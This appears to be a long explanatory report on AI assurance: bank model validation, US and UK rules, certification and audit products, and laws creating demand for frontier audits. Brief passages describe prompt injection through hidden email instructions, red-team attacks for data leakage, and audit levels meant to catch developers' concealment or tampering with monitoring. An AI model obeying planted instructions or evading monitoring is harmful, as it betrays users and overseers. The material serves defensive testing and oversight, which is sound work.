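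Governments have a legitimate role in choosing partners, because intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a hostile state, which a company's identity check could miss. The government could keep that information secret and still publish the selection criteria, the number of applicants it rejects and how to appeal.

The June suspension also showed the danger of depending on a few suppliers. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had to switch off both models abruptly. A bank halfway through a scan would have lost its tool. Banks can reduce this risk by keeping confirmed findings in their own records and arranging access to a second company's model, though a second model would not help if the government restricted both suppliers at once. The second model may also catch flaws that the first misses.

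Limited release is still easier to justify than giving everyone an unrestricted model on the same day. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse of such a model while leaving defenders free to work, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. Until such safeguards exist, some organisations have to get access first, and those whose software other people depend on are a reasonable choice. The argument weakens as similar models become public, because restrictions then hold back defenders more than attackers. The value of the head start depends on how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired by then.

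## How banks check AI models before using them

A bank also has to decide whether a model is good enough for everyday work such as answering customers. Banks have made such decisions for decades about the models they use to price loans, predict losses and flag suspicious payments. They call the process model risk management. Model risk is the chance of losing money because a model was wrong, or because someone used a sound model for a job it didn't suit.

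### From inventory to monitoring

A bank's checks start with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. An entry typically names the model's owner, purpose and known limits, and the data it uses. AI makes a complete inventory harder to keep because suppliers build it into products the bank already has. Some firms told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, that they struggled to check the origin and safety of this embedded AI (FCA, *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing*, 2025).

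The bank then ranks its models by importance, or "materiality". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases materiality on how much business depends on the model's output and on what the output is for. A model that values $40 billion of mortgages matters more than one that predicts how busy a branch will be. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes that would make it material.

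Banks normally have their important models validated by people who did not build them. The validators examine a model's design and assumptions, and compare its outputs with what happened, for example whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans. Validation normally comes before first use, but if a bank urgently needs a model, it may start using it earlier with tighter limits and closer monitoring.

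A senior manager or committee uses the validators' report to approve the model, reject it, or allow it only for some purposes. After launch, the bank keeps checking the model's performance, because customers and markets change. A model that predicted defaults well when interest rates were low may do badly after rates rise.

### The three lines of defence

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, which they call lines of defence. The first is the business that owns the model. Its product managers, data scientists and developers build or buy the model, test it and answer for its results.

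The second is the risk function, which challenges the business. Its validators are often statisticians, mathematicians or economists, and they work with specialists in compliance, data protection and operational risk. The Federal Reserve calls their job "effective challenge", which requires enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

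Internal audit is the third. Auditors check whether the bank followed its own policy and whether that policy works. They generally don't validate the model again. If the policy required validators to read 1,600 replies from a chatbot and they read only 400, an auditor should notice without having to grade any replies.

Validators usually report to the chief risk officer, not to the manager who wants to launch the model. This separation is imperfect because validators still work for the bank and may benefit from a profitable launch. AI companies have published much less about whom their testers report to.

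### The rules now in force

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main American reference for 15 years, until those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

SR 26-2 keeps most of the older ideas but applies them less widely. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, it defines "model" more narrowly. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. A footnote excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning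 model that scores loan applications.

The agencies therefore left out the models that banks probably find hardest to check. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. By June, examiners were already asking about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters.

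The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners published on 4 November, partly fills the gap. The title is the US government's new term for AI. Examiners are to look at how much harm a failure could do, how much the system can do by itself, and how closely people supervise it. These matter more than technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

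The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) emphasises. But banks will probably prepare answers to questions they know examiners may ask, so the framework may work much like a set of expectations.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most state-supervised banks are presumably well below $30 billion, so this guidance may affect them more than SR 26-2 does.

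Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of limiting the damage from weak models. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limited SS1/23 to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital, though the PRA expected all firms to manage model risk.

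The PRA amended SS1/23 in April 2026 but did not replace it. Since 16 April, the PRA has also expected the same firms to apply it when assessing their stress-test models, according to the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026). Financial Institutions News reported that SS1/23 applies to any technology and that regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI. Unlike the American agencies, the PRA has not excluded generative AI.

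| Document | Status in December 2026 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | No longer in force | Predates it |
| SR 26-2 (US, April 2026) | In force, but not enforceable | Outside its scope |
| OCC examiner framework (US, November 2026) | In force for examiners; no requirements for banks | Its main subject |
| SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | In force since May 2024, amended April 2026 | Within its scope; no separate rules |

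A bank that operates in both countries would be sensible to put generative AI through its existing process everywhere, because the British supervisor expects it and American regulators still tell banks to choose suitable controls for tools their guidance doesn't cover.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI. In October 2026 it instead published examples of good and poor practice covering the treatment of customers, accountability and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

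The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, in which firms try out an AI service in real conditions with help from the regulator and its technical partner Advai, a London company that automates AI assurance. The scheme is for services nearly ready to launch. Many firms had told the FCA that their AI projects worked technically but never got past the trial stage, partly because nobody was sure what the regulator would accept.

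NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group, which started in October 2025. Barclays and UBS joined the second in April 2026, and that group is testing uses such as payments by AI agents, support for people choosing investments, and money laundering detection. The FCA (2026) expects to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. So far, there is little public evidence on whether this kind of testing finds problems that a bank's own validators miss.

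### When the bank buys a frontier model

If a bank builds its own credit model, validators can read the code, examine the training data and rebuild the model to see whether they get the same results. With a frontier model bought from a supplier, they can see neither the training data nor the weights. Firms told the FCA in 2025 that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share known biases or margins of error, and some respondents said firms therefore tended to use only in-house models. Later, after engaging with about 140 firms, the FCA called it a "challenge" for firms to judge whether a supplier's AI fits their risk framework (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026)).

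Validators can't do much about this directly, so they test the model on the bank's own work. They give it real customer messages with personal details removed, compare its answers with those of other models and experienced staff, and read whatever the supplier publishes. They may also ask for certificates from outside firms. Because customers' messages are private, the model probably wasn't trained on them, which gives banks an advantage over frontier evaluators.

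Suppliers also change their models, sometimes without telling users. A validation result covers only the version the bank tested, so the bank should keep using that version where the supplier allows it and require advance notice of changes in its contract. It can then compare the old and new versions on the same messages.

Suppose the old version answered 32 of 1,600 messages wrongly. The new version corrected 10 of those errors but made 26 new ones, for a total of 48. The two versions therefore differed on 36 messages, and the new one did worse on 26 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Comparing the totals as if they came from separate samples gives only moderate evidence that the new version is worse.

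A language model may also answer the same message differently each time, so validators can run a subset of messages ten times each to find those with unstable answers. A question that the model gets wrong one time in ten will pass most single tests, but many customers of a large bank may ask it every day.

Validation should cover the whole system, including the bank's instructions to the model, the documents the model can consult, the filters and the employees who check its work. A bank can often reduce risk more by limiting what the system can do than by testing it further. For example, an assistant that can draft a reply but can't send it or move money has fewer ways to do harm.

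The bank also needs a plan for working without the supplier. In October, O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reported the regulator's concern about banks relying too heavily on suppliers. Anthropic's sudden suspension of two models in June showed that customers may get little warning. Another company's model is a usable fallback only if validators have already tested it.

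### A worked example: drafting replies to customers

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers' written questions. Employees will check each draft before sending it. The business unit and the risk function agree that no more than 3% of drafts may contain an error.

Banks first have to define an error. They might count a wrong fee or deadline, an invented policy, or a failure to recognise a complaint, but ignore clumsy wording. Firms asked the FCA whether an AI model has to match the people now doing the work or be clearly better than them. A bank can at least find out how good those people are by grading their replies to the same messages. If they make errors in 4% of replies, a 3% limit for the model is stricter than the current service.

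The validators draw a random sample of 400 messages, and the assistant makes errors in eight of its replies. That is 2%, which looks comfortably below the limit. But another 400 messages might have produced five errors or thirteen. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of replies, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%. It includes rates above 3%, so the validators have not shown that the assistant meets the limit. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 3% would make eight or fewer errors in 400 replies about 15% of the time.

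If they had sampled 1,600 messages and found 32 errors, the rate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to about 1.4%–2.8%. The whole interval would be below 3%, so the assistant would meet the limit at that level of confidence.

| Replies | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval | Limit of 3% shown to be met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% | No |
| 1,600 | 32 | 2% | 1.4% to 2.8% | Yes |

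Validators should choose the sample size before they start. If they keep adding messages and stop as soon as the interval falls below 3%, they give a bad assistant many chances to pass by luck. A good assistant can also fail by bad luck. With 1,600 messages, an assistant can make at most 34 errors and still pass, so one with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about two times in three. A bank that finds this too harsh needs to use a larger sample rather than interpret the result more leniently.

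The calculation also relies on accurate grading. If the graders notice only four in five errors, the 32 they found correspond to about 40 real ones, and the top of the interval rises from 2.8% to about 3.5%. The test then no longer shows that the error rate is within the limit. Having two people grade each reply separately helps reveal missed errors, though both may miss the same ones.

The 3% limit applies to drafts. If employees catch three out of four errors, 0.5% of the replies customers receive will be wrong. But employees may stop reading carefully once most drafts are good. Validators can test this by planting mistakes in some drafts, counting how many of them employees catch, and removing any they miss before the replies go to customers.

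### Rare errors that cost a lot

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 80 of the 1,600 messages were complaints, and the assistant got 16 of those wrong and 16 of the other 1,520. The total is still 32 errors, or 2%, but the error rate for complaints is 20%. Validators should therefore report results separately for complaints, customers in financial difficulty, and other groups where an error matters more.

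Some errors are too rare for a random sample to find reliably. For example, an assistant might tell a fraud victim that there is no need to contact the bank once in every 2,000 replies. A random sample of 1,600 replies would miss this error about 45% of the time. If the assistant drafts 10,000 replies a day, it would make the error five times daily on average.

Validators write tests to find such errors. They might collect 300 different messages from people who seem to be victims of fraud, including some who don't realise it. Even if the assistant handles all 300 correctly, its failure rate for such messages could still be as high as about 1%. If these make up 2% of the 10,000 daily messages, there could be up to two failures a day. The bank might decide this is too many and send every message that mentions fraud straight to a person.

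The bank must keep these results separate from those of the random sample. It also needs a separate limit for serious errors, because counting them towards the 3% would give bad advice to a fraud victim the same weight as a wrong branch opening time. The OCC's framework suggests that monitoring, too, may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

### Fit for use, or dangerous?

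A bank's validator checks whether a model is fit for one use at one bank, while a frontier evaluator checks whether it could cause serious harm anywhere, so a model can pass either check and fail the other. For example, a model that can break into well-defended computer systems may write excellent replies about overdraft fees, and a small model with no dangerous abilities may get the fees wrong.

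Validating a model for a bank and evaluating it for dangerous capabilities require different tests. The bank's validator uses ordinary messages, like those customers will send, and leaves on the safeguards that an evaluator of dangerous capabilities often removes. A system card that reports low biological risk is almost no help in deciding whether to use the model to handle mortgage complaints.

A validator's work overlaps more with red teaming when the bank uses agents. An agent that can read customers' emails and change their accounts might follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email. To test for this, the validator has to think like an attacker and needs many of the same skills as a red team.

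Validators also tend to have more influence over the outcome. Effective challenge includes the standing to get a model changed, and a bank can refuse to use a model that its validators reject. Outside evaluators of frontier models rarely have comparable influence. But a bank's refusal protects only that bank and its customers, because the supplier can still sell the model to others.

### How many people do this work

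There are few public figures on the size of validation teams at named banks, so it is hard to say whether the teams are growing as fast as banks' use of AI. However, after talks with firms in late 2025, the Bank of England reported that cautious risk functions and traditional validation methods were slowing the use of AI, according to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026). Firms wanted clearer expectations on testing. Some of the delay may be unnecessary, and some may come from validators finding real problems, but it is hard to tell which from outside the bank.

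If two people each spend three minutes on every one of the 1,600 replies, grading takes 160 hours. A bank that retests 50 such assistants four times a year, as suppliers change their models, would need 32,000 hours of grading a year, or about 20 full-time employees. Few banks would test every assistant this thoroughly. A more realistic plan is to do so only for the most consequential uses and have another AI model grade the rest, with people checking a sample of its grades.

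## Assurance firms and what they sell

A bank that can't inspect a supplier's model may ask for a certificate or report from an outside firm. Accountants, certification bodies, specialist auditors, software companies and insurers now sell something of this kind. Most of the work concerns ordinary business uses of AI, and probably few of the sellers have ever tested an unreleased frontier model.

### The sellers

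Large accountancy firms such as Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC already give opinions on companies' accounts and computer controls, and can extend that work to AI. Certification bodies, such as the British standards body BSI, inspect an organisation against a published standard. Specialist auditors such as Advai, the FCA's technical partner, test AI systems directly. Software companies such as Mindgard sell tools that clients use to attack their own systems.

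Insurers mostly use assurance done by others. *One year on* (2026), by the British technology trade body techUK, reports that insurers are factoring assurance into decisions about cover, and that investors and corporate buyers are also asking for it. McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, following its competitor Beazley. But Snape (2026) reports in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that much AI risk still falls under ordinary policies for cyber attacks, professional mistakes and directors' liability.

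### What the 524 firms do

The usual figures for Britain come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what the firms produced minus what they bought from other businesses to produce it, so it differs from revenue, although ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) describes the £1.01 billion as revenue.

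The government dates the figures to 2024. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the analysis, apparently under a contract that Contracts Finder (2023) lists as running from November 2023 to March 2024, so the figures probably describe the market around the start of 2024. techUK was still quoting them in September 2026.

DSIT's definition is broad. It covers consulting and training as well as technical tools, and it includes AI developers:

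| Kind of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 |
| Specialist AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

Developers and specialists employ 96% of the workforce. That leaves about 500 people at the other 215 firms, which presumably include the big accountancy firms. The UK government's 2025 roadmap counts 524 firms in its foreword but later estimates that there are 161 "UK-based assurance firms". Both figures may be right under different definitions. Providers told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that nobody agrees on which services count as assurance.

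DSIT projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. The roadmap raised this to more than £18.8 billion if barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow about 18.5% a year for 11 years to reach the lower figure and about 30% a year to reach the higher one. The higher figure is better read as a hopeful scenario than a forecast. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, January 2026) found that a range of factors were still limiting both supply and demand.

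These figures give little indication of who can test a frontier model. The largest group in the count consists of developers, who are not third parties when they check their own systems. The count also leaves out non-profits and academic institutes, so it would exclude METR even if it were British. Customers mostly want other services. In DSIT's survey of business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red-teaming.

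Frontier auditing would also be a very small part of the market. If ten developers each bought a $2 million audit every year, they would spend $20 million, or one or two per cent of the £1.01 billion market.

### Four products compared

| Product | What the assessor examines | Who does it | Criteria | What a buyer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | How an organisation governs its AI | A certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working system for managing AI |
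| Assurance opinion | A written statement by the company | An accountancy firm | Criteria fixed beforehand and open to readers | The statement holds, to a limited or reasonable level of assurance |
| Technical test report | One version of an AI system | A test laboratory or specialist | Measures and pass marks in a standard or contract | That version got these results on these tests |
| AIUC-1 certificate with insurance | One AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an auditor it accredits | AIUC-1 | The agent went through the tests, and an insurer will cover some losses |

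### Management-system certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. The certification audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the system's documents and design, then check whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

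A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 to add AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. It was needed because an auditor who is good at checking a factory's quality procedures may know nothing about training data. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers. British, American and Dutch bodies have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

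A buyer can conclude from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that someone competent has looked at how the certified company runs its AI work. The certificate does not show that any particular model is accurate or safe, because the standard sets no pass mark for models.

### Assurance opinions

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the firm gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that a company's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, it does less work and reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest the statement was wrong. The main international standard for assurance outside financial accounts is ISAE 3000, which applies to many subjects and contains no tests for AI.

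Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. The shops want reassurance, so the company states in writing that, from January to June, an employee approved every refund above £500 before the agent paid it, and every change to the agent passed the company's release tests before going live.

**Acceptance.** Before taking the job, the accountancy firm checks its independence, including whether anyone on the team owns shares in the company and whether the firm's own consultants designed the approval system. If the consultants designed it, the team would be checking its colleagues' work, and the firm should probably decline. The partner also has to be satisfied that the claim is specific enough to check and that the company will hand over its records.

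**Criteria.** The team and the company then agree on what the statement means. They might count an approval only if the log shows a named employee and a time before the payment, and they might define a "change" to include new instructions to the agent as well as a new model. Readers need these definitions because a looser meaning of "change" could make the same statement true.

**Evidence.** Software matches each of the 9,000 refunds above £500 in the payment log to an approval. An associate also compares the log to the company's bank statements, because the matching can't detect refunds missing from the log. Others on the team watch employees to see whether they read the cases before approving them.

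The agent changed 14 times in the six months. An AI specialist compares the date of each change with the date of its tests and reruns some of the tests. One set of new instructions went live two days before the company tested it.

**Opinion.** The partner decides whether this matters enough to affect readers. If it does, the firm gives a qualified opinion, which confirms the statement except for that change. If the company had refused to provide the test records, the firm might have had to qualify its opinion for lack of evidence or give none.

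For limited assurance, the team would have relied more on interviews and on reading the company's policies. It could easily have missed the late test and honestly reported that nothing had come to its attention. Even from the stronger opinion, the shops can't tell whether the refunds went to the right people or whether a fraudster could trick the agent.

A typical team has a partner who signs the opinion, a manager who plans the work and a few associates who collect most of the evidence. A specialist, from the firm's technology practice or from outside, joins for part of the job. A senior colleague from outside the team may review the file before the partner signs. The partner remains responsible for the whole opinion, including the specialist's part, which is a problem if the partner can't tell good red-teaming from bad. This lack of expertise matters much more when the team is assessing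 a claim that a frontier model can't help build a weapon than when it is comparing dates.

### Technical test reports

BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service examines an AI system's algorithms, models and data to check whether the system performs as intended. BSI bases the work on technical standards, including one for measuring bias, so that another tester could repeat it.

A test report is the most direct evidence about a system, but it also becomes outdated fastest. Its value also depends on whether the tester chose sensible measures. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics that could cause harm. A buyer should therefore check what the tester measured before looking at the score.

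### AIUC-1 and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC authorised, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's controls and helps close them. It then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios, such as hidden instructions to leak data. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence against the standard. Sensiba, another AIUC-1 auditor, says this evidence includes production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. The certificate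 lasts 12 months, but AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

Certification also gives the client access to insurance. In August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with an AIUC-1 certificate, which came with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). The voice company ElevenLabs has also obtained insurance for its agents through certification.

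In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The client chooses which of its agents to certify and which auditor to hire. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

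AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a better safeguard than most certifiers have, but its strength depends on who pays the claims. Insurers in the Lloyd's market underwrite the policies, so they may bear most of the losses. If so, they have the strongest reason to be strict, and AIUC's incentive is mainly to keep their business. Policies also cap what an insurer pays. An insurer with a $50 million cap loses the same amount whether an agent causes $50 million of damage or $5 billion, so insurance does less to discourage the extreme harms that worry frontier evaluators.

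Another problem is that AIUC tests systems after helping to close gaps in them. Independence rules for accountancy firms exist partly to prevent this.

The certificate is still useful evidence, since someone has attacked the agent and looked at its controls. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model version and data it covers, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A vendor can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone, so those need particular attention.

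### Assurance levels for frontier AI

In January 2026, Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, led a proposal for audits that would assess a whole frontier developer, which none of these products was designed to do. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

An audit can be right about what it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. An auditor may find that a developer's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A product can also change after the audit, or two components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how far an audit has ruled out such mistakes.

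| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
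| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

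An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the company's statements about anything the auditor can't test, and some industries would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have collected themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is partly based on arms control and might one day be used to check whether the United States and China are complying with an agreement.

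The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible when it was written. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is probably among the closest so far to AAL-2, although it addressed only one question about the company.

The levels would help readers most by making auditors state what they could have missed. The proposal acknowledges that its cost figures are loose estimates, and several million dollars a year seems low for watching every training run at a company the size of OpenAI. Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that might sell such audits, including Apollo Research and AIUC. They know the work well but would gain from more demand for it.

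### Who checks the assurers

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. The British roadmap discusses three less ambitious ways to assure quality.

Professionalisation would mean certifying or registering individuals who have the right skills. The government preferred this approach for the near term but thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. A consortium is now doing preparatory work.

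Process certification would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a bias audit, but it can be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method is harder to update when a better one appears.

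Accreditation would assess whole firms. The government judged the market too immature for this because firms' services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write. There were also few standards to accredit firms against. The government's main example of progress was a UKAS pilot for bodies that certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

This caution is reasonable, since an early quality mark could favour firms that are good at obtaining the mark rather than at testing AI. But it leaves buyers with little help in comparing firms that claim to test AI. Britain's National Physical Laboratory now leads a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to provide common measures. Until it does, official checks will be strongest for management systems and weakest for tests of the models themselves.

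### Paperwork and process

Critics of certification worry that a company can pass by writing good policies. The risk is greater because people rely on the label. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public said they looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks when deciding whether to trust a technology. Someone who sees an ISO certificate on a chatbot's website may well think an expert has tested the chatbot.

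Competition between auditors could make this worse, because clients who want a certificate quickly have little reason to hire a more thorough auditor. Zeltser points out that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports, which American accountants issue on technology companies' controls.

Many of the failures of 2026 were failures of process, such as OpenAI's unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face break-in and Irregular's configuration error. No benchmark score would have revealed these problems, but an auditor who asked which activities were monitored, and then checked the records, might have found at least the unmonitored tests.

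That reply is persuasive only if the auditor checks the records. A management-system auditor who asks only whether the company has a monitoring policy and whether staff follow it could pass a company whose policy leaves out the most dangerous tests. An auditor needs to understand AI agents to notice the omission. ISO/IEC 42006 should help by requiring more expertise from certifiers, though it can't ensure that each auditor knows what to ask.

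An ISO certificate and a short test report may be enough for an AI office assistant that can't take actions. A buyer whose agent can move money needs results from recent test attacks on that agent, as well as evidence that its controls worked over several months. A certificate is only a starting point for assessing a frontier developer's claim about catastrophic risk. The auditor would need access to the models, records and staff, which an accountancy firm can't get unless the developer agrees.

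## Laws and agreements that create demand for outside evaluation

As of December 2026, neither EU nor American law yet requires frontier developers to hire an outside evaluator. The EU's binding rules leave outside evaluation to a voluntary code. Illinois will require audits from 2028. California has regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, and six companies have promised the White House that they will use them.

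| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Outside work | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with binding rules | Developers that sign | Evaluation for systemic risk, with two exceptions | The European Commission can demand information or access, or recall the model |
| Illinois audit law | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Developers of very large models with revenue over $500 million | Annual audit of compliance | The developer publishes the report; the state can sue |
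| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody has to take part | Assessments by organisations the state designates | No set consequence |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by January 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Rules for audits, but no duty to have one | No set consequence for the company |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Audit of internal controls | A board committee reviews the report |

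### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harms.

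The Future of Life Institute lists two exceptions to the commitment. The first covers a model that has already proved comparably safe, which might apply to a minor update. The second covers a developer that makes reasonable efforts to find an evaluator but fails. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the commitment, and a developer that would rather avoid outside evaluation has little reason to help end the shortage.

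The code is stricter about access. It requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, which can include chains of thought, signals from inside the model and the model version with the fewest safeguards.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act by requesting information, getting access to a model or recalling it. The developer has to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, and the Commission can step in if it disagrees, so a bad evaluation result doesn't trigger a recall by itself.

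### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. The state's House had passed it by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

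From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the main section of the law. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. An auditor could therefore ask about research models that the developer never plans to release.

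The auditor doesn't have to test any model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the report that accompanies each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could presumably comply by reporting that none did. The law therefore creates demand for auditors, but only indirectly for the kind of pre-release testing that METR or SecureBio does.

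The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report also names the people who did the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and carries the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The developer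 decides what to redact, so the attorney general may be unable to tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or a violation.

A developer can keep selling its model after a bad audit. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is only 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so publicity will probably matter more.

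The law may create some demand before 2028. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers consider a trial audit to find problems before an audit becomes compulsory. The law could also influence other states. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A company could conceivably leave Illinois to avoid an audit, but it could hardly leave all three states if California and New York adopted the same requirement.

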